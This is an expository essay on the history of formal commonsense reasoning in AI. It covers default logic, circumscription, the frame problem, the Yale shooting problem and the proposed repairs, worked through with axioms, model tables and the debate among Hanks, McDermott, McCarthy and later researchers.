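# What the attempt to formalize commonsense inference teaches about counterfactual reasoning in AI

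## Default reasoning and the problem of what stays the same

An inference is non-monotonic if new information can make its conclusion no longer follow. Much everyday reasoning about change is non-monotonic. A driver who left a car on Elm Street at nine concludes at noon that it is still there. If a neighbour then mentions that the city towed every car on the block at ten, the driver drops the conclusion, even though the beliefs behind it are still true. The car was on Elm Street at nine, and cars do normally stay where people leave them. From the late 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence, among them John McCarthy at Stanford University and Raymond Reiter at the University of British Columbia, built formal logics for inferences of this kind. These logics sometimes allowed conclusions that nobody intended. The reasons are relevant to current AI agents, which have to judge what would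 happen, or would have happened, under a different action.

### Why classical logic is not enough

In classical logic, adding facts never removes a conclusion. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy traced this property, called monotonicity, to the definition of a proof. A proof is a list of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom, or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier sentences. If a premise is added, the old list still fits this definition, so the old proof is still valid. The same holds for models, which are the possible states of affairs in which all the premises are true. Every model of the larger set of premises is also a model of the smaller set, so whatever is true in all models of the smaller set is true in all models of the larger one. Adding axioms cannot remove this property, because it comes from the rules of proof rather than from any particular premises.

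The driver therefore needs a default rule, which licenses a conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts it. As a strict rule, "Parked cars stay where they are" is false, and the news about the towing would contradict it. Adding "unless someone tows them, steals them or borrows them" brings the rule closer to the truth, but the driver would then have to prove that none of these things happened before concluding anything, and the list of exceptions has no natural end.

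### The situation calculus and the frame problem

The difficulty is at its worst in reasoning about actions. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) sets out the situation calculus, a language for programs that decide what to do by proving that a plan will work. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one in full, so a program has only some facts about it. A fluent is a function from situations to values, used to represent facts that can change over time, such as whether it is raining at a given place. The situation that follows when person p carries out action a in situation s is written result(p, a, s). An action's effect can then be stated as an ordinary logical sentence. For example, if a person in situation s is at a safe and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation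 that results from using the key. The action need not be performed, and the notation can describe several situations with the same clock time, one for each course of action under consideration.

In one of their examples, McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person who looks up a friend's number and dials it will end up in conversation with the friend. Their premises included that the person has a phone book and a telephone, that the book lists the friend, and that the friend is at home. The proof failed because nothing in the premises ruled out that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear or sends the friend out of the house. They therefore could not infer that the person still had a telephone and the friend was still at home after the look-up. They added the missing non-effects by hand, which they called "quite ad hoc", and named the general difficulty the frame problem. The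 problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect.

A frame axiom records one non-effect of an action, and the number of axioms needed grows quickly. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two actions, painting and moving, and two fluents, colour and position. Of the four pairs of action and fluent, two are effects (painting changes colour, moving changes position) and two need frame axioms. Without the axiom that moving an object does not change its colour, one can prove that a red object painted blue and then moved to the garden is in the garden, but not that it is blue. With M actions and N fluents there are M × N pairs, and nearly all of them need a frame axiom because most actions leave most fluents unchanged. If a household robot has 100 actions, the world has 1,000 fluents, and each action changes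 five of them, the programmer has to write 500 effect axioms and 99,500 frame axioms.

The driver on Elm Street uses one assumption instead of that table. This assumption, called persistence, is that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. Stating persistence as a default rule is the obvious solution to the frame problem, but two related problems complicate it.

The qualification problem is that the conditions an action needs in order to succeed cannot all be listed. McCarthy's example is crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible with each other, and anyone can think of a further requirement. The telephone call raises the same problem. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways it could fail, from a torn-out page to the friend's sudden incapacity, and observed that the list could go on as long as one liked.

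The ramification problem is the problem of deriving an action's indirect effects. When a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, the spoon moves too, though no axiom about taking cups covers spoons. If the robot applies a simple rule of persistence, assuming that the spoon stays where it was, it will wrongly conclude that the spoon is still in the cupboard.

McCarthy and Hayes sketched an answer in 1969. A program would hold sentences of the form "normally, X", and if X was consistent with everything else it held, it could infer "probably X". They warned that this was very tentative and might prove useless. Ten years later Reiter published a logic with much the same structure.

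### Default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A theory in default logic consists of a set of hard facts and a set of default rules. Each rule has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a conclusion:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

Anyone who believes the prerequisite, and whose beliefs are consistent with the justification, may believe the conclusion. "Birds typically fly" becomes

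Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

Here the justification is the same as the conclusion, which makes the rule a "normal" default. Default logic is meant for the prototypical sense of "most", not the purely statistical one. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, illustrated the difference with "most birds fly" and "most voters prefer Carter". People who hear that Polly is a bird are ready to assume that Polly flies, but people who hear that Maureen is a voter do not assume that she prefers Carter.

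An extension is one consistent set of beliefs reached by applying the default rules as far as they go. The exact definition needs some care, because a conclusion drawn late can contradict a justification relied on early. Reiter's way round this is to guess the finished set of beliefs and then check it. In the version in University of Groningen's *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning*, one takes any candidate set S and forms the smallest set G(S) that meets three conditions:

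- it contains the hard facts;
- it contains all its own logical consequences;
- it contains the conclusion of every default rule whose prerequisite is in G(S) and whose justifications S does not contradict.

A guessed set S is an extension exactly when G(S) = S, meaning that the rules, with their consistency checks made against S, produce exactly S.

The standard example is a bird called Tweety. The only fact is Bird(Tweety), and the only rule is the default that birds fly. If we guess that the final beliefs are "Tweety is a bird", "Tweety flies" and their consequences, nothing in the guess contradicts Flies(Tweety), so the rule applies and the result matches the guess exactly. If we leave out "Tweety flies", the rule still applies and adds it, so the result no longer matches the guess, and the guess fails. There is only one extension, and in it Tweety flies. If we then add the facts that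 Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, the justification Flies(Tweety) is no longer consistent with the facts, and the rule does not apply. In the only extension, Tweety now does not fly, even though we have kept every earlier premise.

Some theories have no extension. For example, a rule might permit the conclusion "not A" whenever A is consistent with one's beliefs. If those beliefs don't include "not A", the rule adds it, but adding it makes A inconsistent with them, so the rule no longer supports the conclusion. Reiter proved that theories made up only of normal defaults always have at least one extension, though they can have several.

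### Circumscription

McCarthy came to the problem from puzzles. Suppose someone is told that three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If bridges are excluded, the person proposes a helicopter. When told the intended solution, they object that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy wanted a form of inference that would conclude from the statement of the puzzle that there is no bridge and nothing wrong with the boat, and that would withdraw the conclusion if the statement mentioned a bridge.

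McCarthy and Hayes doubted that people ordinarily have the numbers they would need to solve the problem with probabilities instead. McCarthy later argued that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they have drawn up any list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. This suggests that something else has to supply the normal case first, though it is not an argument against using probabilities once the list exists.

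Circumscription restricts inference to the models in which a chosen predicate applies to as few things as possible. If the axioms are that A, B and C are blocks, circumscribing "block" lets us conclude that there are no other blocks. Adding the axiom that D is a block removes that conclusion. For default reasoning, the chosen predicate is usually "abnormal", and a minimal model is one whose set of abnormalities cannot be reduced without violating the axioms.

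TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) uses two axioms in its Tweety example: every bird that is not abnormal flies, and Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is the only individual, there are four possible combinations of whether Tweety is abnormal and whether Tweety flies.

| Tweety is abnormal | Tweety flies | Satisfies the axioms | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | yes |
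| yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no |

It does not follow in classical logic that Tweety flies, because in one of the three models that satisfy the axioms, Tweety is abnormal and does not fly. Circumscription keeps only the model in which Tweety is not abnormal, and in that model Tweety flies. If we add an axiom that penguins are abnormal and do not fly, and Tweety is a penguin, that model no longer satisfies the axioms and the conclusion no longer follows.

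The table hides a decision. McCarthy's 1980 definition compared two models only if they agreed on every predicate other than the one to be minimized. On that definition the first and third rows are not comparable, since they disagree about flying, so both count as minimal and nothing follows about Tweety. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, therefore let other chosen predicates vary during the minimization. With A for the axioms, ab for "abnormal" and both ab and flies free to vary, the condition is

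A(ab, flies) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀flies′ [ A(ab′, flies′) ∧ ∀x (ab′(x) → ab(x)) → ∀x (ab(x) → ab′(x)) ]

The formula means that the axioms hold and that no other assignment of abnormality and flight satisfying them makes strictly fewer things abnormal. Whoever writes the axioms chooses which predicates to vary, and the choice affects the result. McCarthy's fuller set of axioms treats birds as exceptions to the rule that things in general do not fly. If "bird" and the names of the species vary too, the fewest things are abnormal in a world without birds. McCarthy proposed to keep such choices in a separate "policy" database and admitted that this was somewhat unsatisfactory. The selection criterion, which determines which of several consistent outcomes counts as the answer, was thus no longer part of the ordinary facts about birds.

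McCarthy also applied the method to the frame problem. An object's location stays the same after an event unless the object is abnormal in that respect, and moving an object makes it abnormal in that respect. Colour is handled the same way, with painting as the event that makes the object abnormal. For the household robot, 1,000 persistence axioms and 500 statements of abnormality would replace the 99,500 frame axioms. However, the Yale shooting problem soon showed that the minimal models were not always the ones the programmer intended.

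### The Nixon diamond

More than one extension is not in itself a fault. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both. In default logic the rules are

Quaker(x) : Pacifist(x) / Pacifist(x)

Republican(x) : ¬Pacifist(x) / ¬Pacifist(x)

Applying the Quaker rule first makes Nixon a pacifist, which blocks the Republican rule. Applying the Republican rule first does the reverse. There are therefore two extensions, and nothing in the facts favours either. Circumscription likewise gives two minimal models, one in which Nixon is an abnormal Quaker and one in which he is an abnormal Republican, so McCarthy could conclude only that Nixon was one or the other. A cautious reasoner, who accepts only what holds in every extension, rightly has no opinion about Nixon's pacifism. Reiter and Criscuolo, whose original example concerned a man called John, also thought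 that one should assume nothing, though they preferred to rewrite the rules so that neither applied to a person who was both a Quaker and a Republican.

Their example of the employed student has almost the same form but a different right answer. University students are typically adults, adults are typically employed, and university students are typically not employed. Given that Maureen is a student, these rules also produce two extensions, one in which she has a job and one in which she doesn't. Here only the second is acceptable, because what people know about students should override what they know about adults in general. The first is an anomalous extension, one that obeys the written axioms but that their author did not intend. Maureen's case differs from Nixon's because of background knowledge that the rules leave out, so the two cases can't be distinguished by counting extensions.

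Whenever an agent chooses between actions, it must compare outcomes, at most one of which will occur, and decide what else stays the same in each. McCarthy and Hayes illustrated this with a Mr Smith, who has been offered $250 for his car and is going to refuse. The situation in which he sells is not completely defined, since details such as his mood and how quickly he would get back to the office are left open, but he still has to know enough about it to turn the offer down.

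## The Yale shooting problem worked through

By the mid-1980s logicians had closely examined the technical properties of default logic and circumscription. People who built programs for understanding stories or conversations used default rules informally and hoped that the logic would support them. But hardly anyone had checked whether the logics gave the conclusions their users had in mind. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott did so in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986). They used an example simple enough that nobody could doubt the right answer, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. The Yale shooting problem is named after Yale University, where they worked. McDermott and Jon Doyle had devised one of the three logics that failed the test.

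The example is a case of what Hanks and McDermott called temporal projection. The task is to work out which facts are true at the end, given a description of the starting situation, a list of events and some rules about what causes what.

### The four axioms

The notation follows the situation calculus, except that RESULT(e, s) omits the person and takes only an event and a situation. T(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s. AB(f, e, s) is McCarthy's abnormality predicate, here with three arguments, and means that something about event e, occurring in situation s, makes f stop being true. The paper does not name the victim, but later writers called him Fred.

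1. T(ALIVE, S0). Fred is alive in the starting situation.
2. ∀s T(LOADED, RESULT(LOAD, s)). The gun is loaded after any loading.
3. ∀s [ T(LOADED, s) → AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, s) ∧ T(DEAD, RESULT(SHOOT, s)) ]. If the gun is loaded, shooting it leaves Fred dead, and the shot is abnormal with respect to his staying alive.
4. ∀f ∀e ∀s [ T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s)) ]. A fluent that is true before an event is still true afterwards, unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

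Fred is always either alive or dead, and the gun is always either loaded or unloaded. Axiom 4, the assumption of persistence, replaces the whole table of frame axioms. There is no axiom about waiting, because nothing of interest is supposed to happen during a wait.

The story then runs through three further situations:

S1 = RESULT(LOAD, S0)

S2 = RESULT(WAIT, S1)

S3 = RESULT(SHOOT, S2)

Very little follows from the axioms in classical logic. Fred is alive in S0 and the gun is loaded in S1, but we cannot prove that Fred survives the loading, because the axioms allow ALIVE to be abnormal with respect to LOAD. McCarthy meant circumscription to fill this gap by minimizing AB, so that a fluent changes only where the axioms force it to.

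### Two minimal models

The natural way to apply the proposal is to start at S0 and work forward. Nothing forces ALIVE to be abnormal with respect to loading, so we assume that it isn't, and by axiom 4 Fred is alive in S1. Nothing forces either ALIVE or LOADED to be abnormal with respect to waiting, so both carry over to S2. The gun is therefore loaded when it is fired, and by axiom 3 Fred dies. The only abnormality is AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, S2), as anybody would expect.

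Hanks and McDermott then built a different model by starting with the shot. Nothing we have assumed so far forces ALIVE to be abnormal with respect to the shot, so we assume that it isn't. Axiom 3, read backwards, then implies that the gun is not loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, so axiom 4, also read backwards, implies that LOADED was abnormal with respect to waiting. Everything else can be normal. In this model the gun stops being loaded during the wait, and Fred survives.

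| Situation | Preceding event | Intended model | Anomalous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | none | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| S1 | load | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| S2 | wait | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| S3 | shoot | Fred dead, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| Only abnormality | | AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, S2) | AB(LOADED, WAIT, S1) |

(The gun is still loaded in S3 of the intended model because no axiom says that firing empties it. That is an oversimplification, but it makes no difference to Fred.)

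Both models satisfy all four axioms. To see that both are minimal, and that no other set of abnormalities is, consider the gun in S2. Either it is loaded or it isn't. If it is, axiom 3 makes ALIVE abnormal with respect to the shot. If it isn't, axiom 4 makes LOADED abnormal with respect to the wait. The axioms therefore imply

AB(LOADED, WAIT, S1) ∨ AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, S2)

Every model has at least one of these two abnormalities, and each model in the table has exactly one. Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so neither model eliminates the other. Letting T vary along with AB, as McCarthy's 1985 version of circumscription permits, does not help, because the two sets are still incomparable. Counting abnormalities instead of comparing sets would not help either, since each model has one. *Causality, Modality and Explanation* (2008) also finds that the difficulty remains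 under both ways of measuring change.

Circumscription supports only what is true in all the minimal models. We can therefore conclude that Fred is alive in S2, but not whether he is alive or dead in S3.

In S1 the gun is loaded, so axiom 3 makes ALIVE abnormal with respect to a shot in S1, even though nobody fires then. Hanks and McDermott considered only the events that actually occur. Including events that don't occur would still not yield the intended conclusion, because each model would still have an abnormality that the other lacks.

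In *Default non-monotonic logic*, Mott reached the same result with different axioms, written to run in Prolog, a logic programming language. Mott minimized a predicate for a fact's coming to an end instead of one for abnormality. Events such as the shot also end, so each model contains five endings, four of which appear in both. In the anomalous model, the fifth is the end of the gun's being loaded. Deleting it to make the model smaller leaves the gun loaded until the shot, so the end of the victim's life has to be added in its place. Mott called the unloaded gun "the very sort of idiot outcome" that McCarthy had introduced circumscription to exclude. Other such outcomes are the sea monster and the leaking boat in the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals.

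### The same result in default logic

The fault might have been peculiar to circumscription, so Hanks and McDermott restated the problem in Reiter's default logic. The four axioms become the hard facts. In place of minimization there is a single default rule, with no prerequisite, for every choice of fluent, event and situation:

: ¬AB(f, e, s) / ¬AB(f, e, s)

We believe that a fluent is normal with respect to an event whenever it is consistent to believe so. This is a normal default, so there must be at least one extension.

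The Yale shooting problem has two extensions. The anomalous one passes Reiter's test, in which we guess a finished set of beliefs and check that the default rules reproduce it. Suppose we guess that ALIVE is normal with respect to the shot in S2 and that the gun has come unloaded during the wait. For each event in the story, the default rule supplies the normality assumptions we guessed. It doesn't supply the assumption that LOADED is normal with respect to the wait, because our guess implies the opposite. Applying the rules therefore yields exactly the set we guessed, so the set is an extension. The intended story passes in the same way.

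Hanks and McDermott found the same pair of outcomes in McDermott's own non-monotonic logic. They also replaced the situation calculus with a version of McDermott's logic of time, and the problem recurred in all three systems.

Reiter thought of default reasoning as selecting one extension and reasoning within it until new information forces a change. On that view, an agent could avoid the problem by adopting the extension in which Fred dies. Hanks and McDermott replied that default logic has no way to single out one extension, so any preference between extensions has to come from outside it. They therefore counted a sentence as a conclusion only if it belonged to every extension, the same cautious standard that circumscription applies to minimal models. Both approaches fail here. A cautious agent can't conclude whether Fred survives, and an agent that picks an extension arbitrarily may confidently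 expect him to survive a shot from a gun that someone has just loaded.

### How one rule can conflict with itself

Hanks and McDermott used the Nixon diamond as their example of a theory that should have two extensions. Anyone who lists its defaults can see that they conflict in Nixon's case.

In the shooting story there is only one default rule, and no instance of it contradicts another directly. That the gun stays loaded during a wait and that Fred stays alive through a shot are both reasonable things to assume, taken separately. The conflict comes from the axioms that connect them. Working forward, the chain of inference is

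¬AB(LOADED, WAIT, S1) ⇒ T(LOADED, S2) ⇒ AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, S2)

and working backward it is

¬AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, S2) ⇒ ¬T(LOADED, S2) ⇒ AB(LOADED, WAIT, S1)

In each chain, assuming that one thing is normal lets us prove that another is abnormal. Whichever assumption we make first blocks the other, so their order determines whether Fred lives. Neither circumscription nor default logic sets that order. In *The Logic of Persistence*, Kautz similarly concluded that these systems do not assign priorities to default inferences.

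The Yale shooting problem is more like the case of Maureen, the student who may or may not have a job, than Nixon's, because only one of the extensions is acceptable. In Maureen's case the more specific rule should take precedence, but here no rule is more specific, since all the instances of the default have the same form and differ only in the fluent, the event and the situation.

The backward chain is reasonable when there is evidence that Fred survived. If a witness reports that Fred was alive after the shot, the intended model is impossible, and the best conclusion these axioms allow is that the gun came unloaded while the shooter waited. The anomalous model arises because the logics allow the same inference from the mere assumption that Fred stays alive. An agent deciding whether to pull the trigger has no such report, and the gun's condition during the wait does not depend on whether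 Fred survives afterwards.

Mott's program gives some support to this explanation. When Mott ran the story in Prolog, the victim died, although the same axioms have two minimal models under circumscription. Mott could not say what the Prolog interpreter was doing beyond minimizing, but the program suggests an answer. To establish that the victim is dead at time 3, the interpreter has to establish that the gun was loaded at time 2, so it must check whether anything unloaded the gun at time 1. No rule in the program concludes that anything did, so the search fails, Prolog treats the failure as a "no", and the gun stays loaded. Prolog uses the rule about shooting only from cause to effect, never in reverse from a living victim to an unloaded gun, so the anomalous model never arises.

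### Chronological minimality

If the forward order gives the right answer, one could require it. One would then assume normality at each time in turn, from the earliest to the latest, and prefer the models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott called this requirement chronological minimality, a name they took from Yoav Shoham, who was developing a logic based on it.

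Kautz gave an exact definition of an ordering of this kind. Say that a fluent is clipped at the moment it becomes false. Model M is at least as good as model N if, for every clipping in M, one of two things is true:

- the same clipping occurs in N;
- N contains some earlier clipping that does not occur in M.

The only clipping in the intended model is Fred's death at the shot. The anomalous model has an earlier clipping that the intended model lacks, the unloading of the gun, so the intended model is at least as good. The anomalous model is not at least as good as the intended one, because the intended model has no clipping before the time the gun becomes unloaded in the anomalous model. The intended model is therefore strictly better, so the conclusion is that Fred dies.

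Hanks and McDermott argued that none of the published forms of circumscription could express this preference. Those forms compare sets of abnormalities by whether one contains another, regardless of when the abnormalities occur. Default logic has a similar limitation, because a default rule cannot specify that another rule must be applied first. A computer program can easily impose such an order. Hanks had written one that worked forward in time to determine which facts persist. As Kautz describes it, the program concluded that the victim dies because it established whether the gun was still loaded before it established whether he was still alive.

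Hanks and McDermott acknowledged that the criterion has its own limits. If several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded, but under chronological minimality it would stay loaded indefinitely. The criterion assumes that facts persist until something contradicts them, which is adequate for a short pause but not for every fluent over every length of time.

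### Whether the logic does any of the reasoning

Two repairs already existed when the paper appeared. Shoham's logic built the preference for late change into its definition of a model. Vladimir Lifschitz had proposed pointwise circumscription, which minimizes a predicate one point at a time, in an order that the user specifies with a formula. Here a point is a combination of fluent, event and situation, and the formula can put earlier points first.

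Hanks and McDermott accepted that such methods could produce the right answer in cases like this one, but still objected to them. Circumscription had been attractive because one simple operation, the same for every problem, would minimize predicates in just the right way. The repair requires someone to find a complicated axiom for the particular problem, chosen only because it yields conclusions already known to be correct on other grounds. In their view, the real theory of temporal reasoning was chronological minimality, and writing it as a logical axiom added little: "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around." They would have thought more highly of the axiom if it had also led to conclusions that nobody had foreseen. They argued that, in practice, the consequences of circumscribing a large theory were hard to work out and might not be what the user wanted.

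The 1987 journal version, which Mott quotes, adds the criticism that people who used circumscription began with the conclusion they wanted, used it to choose an instance of the circumscription axiom, and then checked that the conclusion followed. Kautz's repair is a fair example. To prove that the victim dies, Kautz uses intuition to list which facts end and when, substitutes that list into a modified circumscription formula, and then verifies that it fits. The proof is valid, and guessing an answer before checking it is acceptable in mathematics. But an agent cannot use this method to find out what a shot will do, because the method starts from a list of the shot's effects.

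Mott took this second complaint as a reason to work harder on methods of drawing inferences, since the field had concentrated on validating them, but not as a reason to give up on logic. Mott suggested that common sense might result from several simple mechanisms working together, including minimization, and cited as evidence the Prolog program, which does more than minimize.

### McCarthy's reply

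McCarthy replied before the conference paper came out. Hanks and McDermott had circulated a longer report in October 1985. Kautz quotes its conclusion that logic would look "less and less attractive" as a language for AI if default logics could not represent a significant part of this reasoning and a program described it better. McCarthy's *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), filed on 17 January, agreed that the report raised important problems for AI but disputed how much it had shown.

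The report had treated the Nixon diamond as a problem for circumscription, on the ground that coherent deduction needs a single minimal model. McCarthy called this a mistake. He argued that minimizing abnormality over a large collection of facts should settle the questions it can and leave the others open. If the database also includes the rules that Republicans are normally conservative and that Quakers normally affirm rather than swear, circumscription leaves Nixon's pacifism open but still implies that he is conservative and that he affirms.

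This is a good defence of circumscription in Nixon's case, where the conference paper agrees that two extensions are no defect. It does little to defend the method in Fred's case, because circumscription was supposed to determine whether he dies. McCarthy acknowledged that the current version of circumscription, combined with the current abnormality theories, did not do what was wanted in some cases. He wrote that it was not yet clear whether the method, the theories or both needed to change.

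McCarthy's stronger point was that Hanks and McDermott had drawn surprisingly general conclusions about logic from so little evidence. He thought all three logics might handle the problem with revised axioms, for example "by reifying causes", that is, treating causes as things the axioms can refer to. To establish a definite negative result, researchers would have to find a general property of commonsense reasoning that logic-based systems lack. He noted that they had done this once already, when they discovered that common sense is non-monotonic and that everything previously regarded as logic was monotonic.

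Hanks and McDermott had varied the logic and the representation of time, but they had kept the idea that persistence means minimizing abnormality. Their claim that the logics were "inherently incapable" of this kind of reasoning was broader than what they had tested. A critical review of their journal article, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), concluded that the claim remained "at best, unproved", and gave an example of how much the result depends on the set-up. If a situation is just a combination of alive or dead with loaded or unloaded, and waiting changes nothing, then S2 is the same situation as S1. Axiom 3 already makes ALIVE abnormal with respect to a shot in S1, whether or not anyone fires, so the fatal shot in S2 adds no abnormality. The anomalous model contains that abnormality as well as the one from the gun becoming unloaded, so it is no longer minimal, and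 it follows that Fred dies.

The reviewer's argument is correct for a world with two fluents, but not if a situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant, as McCarthy and Hayes defined it. Something in the universe always changes during a wait, so S1 and S2 would be different situations and the anomalous model would return. Still, the example shows that describing the story differently can change the answer while the four axioms and the rule for minimizing stay the same.

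Later work supported McCarthy's view that a solution was possible. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, recounts how a default for persistence that Reiter proposed in 1980 was under suspicion for years, until developments in logic programming and related fields vindicated it. The charge that the selection criterion really determines the conclusion is harder to dismiss, because people who revise the axioms also do so knowing that Fred is supposed to die. McCarthy's suggestion to represent causes may answer this charge. A reasoner would need ordinary facts about guns for other purposes, including that loading a gun makes it loaded and that waiting does not unload it. If axioms about causes were enough to exclude the anomalous model, much of the selection criterion would become part of what the agent knows about the world.

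## Repairs to the formalisms and the cases that tested them

Proposed solutions to the Yale shooting problem came quickly. Baker and Ginsberg's *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989) cited eight of them and reported that later analysis, "most of it over coffee tables", had found technical flaws in most. Researchers usually found a flaw by changing the story slightly and checking whether the repaired logic still gave the obvious answer.

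### Preferring late changes

The earliest repairs, by Shoham, Kautz and Lifschitz, prefer models in which changes happen as late as possible. Lifschitz's version, pointwise circumscription, considers abnormalities one at a time, whereas ordinary circumscription minimizes the whole set. It rejects a model if any single abnormality could be removed when certain other points are allowed to change. The user specifies those points with a formula, which for the shooting story allows changes only at later points.

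In the anomalous model, the gun comes unloaded during the wait. Removing that abnormality leaves the gun loaded, which creates a new abnormality at the shot. The formula allows this because the shot is later, so the anomalous model is not minimal. In the intended model, the only abnormality is Fred's death at the shot. Removing it would require the gun to come unloaded earlier, which the formula forbids, so only the intended model is minimal.

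The stolen car problem, which Kautz raised against his own method, shows the flaw in this preference. Someone parks a car in the morning, looks out of the office window at time 1000 and sees that it is gone. If changes happen as late as possible, the car was there until just before the owner looked, but a thief could just as well have taken it five minutes after it was parked. An agent that relied on the method would conclude, without evidence, that the thief was still nearby.

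A related problem occurs if we know only that somebody will steal the car eventually. For every model, there is a better one in which the theft happens later, so no model is minimal. Kautz could avoid this by naming the unknown time, because the method compares only models that agree on what each name refers to. He had no such remedy for the stolen car itself. He thought the order of time often gave the right answer because it reflects the order of causation, and that persistence would need "a richer theory of causation".

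Baker and Ginsberg's "murder mystery", adapted from an example of Kautz's, reverses the shooting story. Fred is alive at the start, someone fires the gun and then waits, and at the end Fred is dead. We aren't told whether the gun was loaded, but we would infer that it was and that the shot killed him. If we prefer late changes, Fred survives the shot and dies for no reason during the wait. Preferring early changes would put his death at the shot, but would still not imply that the gun was loaded, because the axioms also allow a shot from an unloaded gun to be abnormal. The preference for late changes therefore works for predictions from a known starting point but fails when the evidence comes from the end of the story.

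### Default rules that run one way

Another option was to keep default logic and rewrite the rules. McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, lists a 1988 proposal by Paul Morris among the workable formalizations within the existing logics. Hanks and McDermott had stated persistence as a hard fact (axiom 4) and used a default rule only to assume normality. Morris made persistence itself the default rule:

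T(f, s) : ¬AB(f, e, s) / T(f, RESULT(e, s))

If a fluent is true before an event, and it is consistent to believe that the event is normal with respect to that fluent, we may conclude that the fluent is still true afterwards. With Axiom 4 removed, we can no longer reason backwards from the gun being unloaded to the conclusion that the wait was abnormal.

We can see the effect by applying Reiter's test. Suppose we guess the anomalous story, in which the gun is unloaded in S2 and Fred survives. This guess is consistent with the assumption that the wait was normal, so the rule applies and adds that the gun is loaded in S2. That contradicts the guess, so the anomalous story fails the test, while the intended story passes.

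The repair fails when a witness reports that Fred was alive after the shot. The facts now imply that the gun was unloaded in S2, but the rule still adds that it was loaded. No set of beliefs passes the test, so there is no extension. The original axioms at least allowed the sensible conclusion that the gun had become unloaded. Adding "and it is consistent that the fluent is still true" to the rule's justification restores that conclusion but also brings back the anomalous extension in the original story.

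Reiter's own 1980 default for persistence had a similar history. *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem* (Lifschitz 2012) presents it as a rule that a relation holding before an action holds afterwards whenever that is consistent. If the deadly effect of a shot is an ordinary implication, this default produces the anomalous extension, because we can read the implication backwards from a living Fred to an unloaded gun. If the effect is a one-way rule like the default, leading from a loaded gun before the shot to a dead Fred after it, the anomalous extension disappears. Logic programs consist of one-way rules, which is why Mott's Prolog program got the story right. Lifschitz follows the default forward to a line of code in the RCS/USA Advisor (2001), a program for the Space Shuttle's manoeuvring jets. Under that line, a wire keeps its value at the next time step unless the program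 can derive that it doesn't.

### Abnormal states instead of abnormal histories

Baker and Ginsberg traced the fault to how a situation is defined. In the shooting story, S2 is in effect the history "load, then wait", so an action can be abnormal after one history and normal after another, even if Fred and the gun are in the same condition both times. Baker and Ginsberg instead attached abnormality to a state, which is a list of the fluents' values, such as [alive, loaded].

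They also added an axiom that every possible state describes at least one situation. So in some situation Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, and a shot there would be abnormal with respect to his staying alive. Every model therefore includes that abnormality. The anomalous model adds a second, so it is no longer minimal, and it follows that Fred dies. The critical review of Hanks and McDermott's article had used the same argument for a world with only two fluents. The new axiom makes the argument more general, because every combination that includes a living Fred and a loaded gun has its own situation, even if the state also records how long the shooter has waited.

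This approach also gives the right answer in the murder mystery. If the gun was loaded, Fred's death requires no abnormality beyond those in every model. If it was unloaded, a further abnormality must have occurred, either at the shot or during the wait.

Baker and Ginsberg then tried a world of three blocks, in which a move succeeds unless something qualifies it, such as another block on top of the one to be moved. They had to minimize qualifications before minimizing changes, because otherwise the world with the fewest changes would be one in which every move fails. This order of priority is again a selection criterion that whoever writes the axioms must supply. The method also needs a complete list of the fluents that make up a state, which Baker and Ginsberg called a fairly restrictive condition.

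### Making causes explicit

McCarthy had suggested treating causes as things the axioms could refer to. Lifschitz and Brian Haugh did this in 1987, and McCarthy attached Lifschitz's axioms for the shooting story as an appendix to a draft of *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). The approach has a predicate for causing, so that

causes(LOAD, LOADED, true)

means that loading makes the gun loaded. A similar axiom makes shooting a cause of Fred's no longer being alive, on condition that the gun is loaded. A fluent changes only if some action causes the change, and circumscription minimizes the causes instead of the abnormalities.

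In the shooting story, the model in which Fred dies now uses a cause that is already among the axioms. The model in which the gun comes unloaded requires waiting to cause unloading. No axiom mentions that cause, so minimization removes it. The murder mystery works for the same reason, since the only listed cause of death is a shot from a loaded gun. Ordinary knowledge about guns now provides much of what the selection criterion had to supply.

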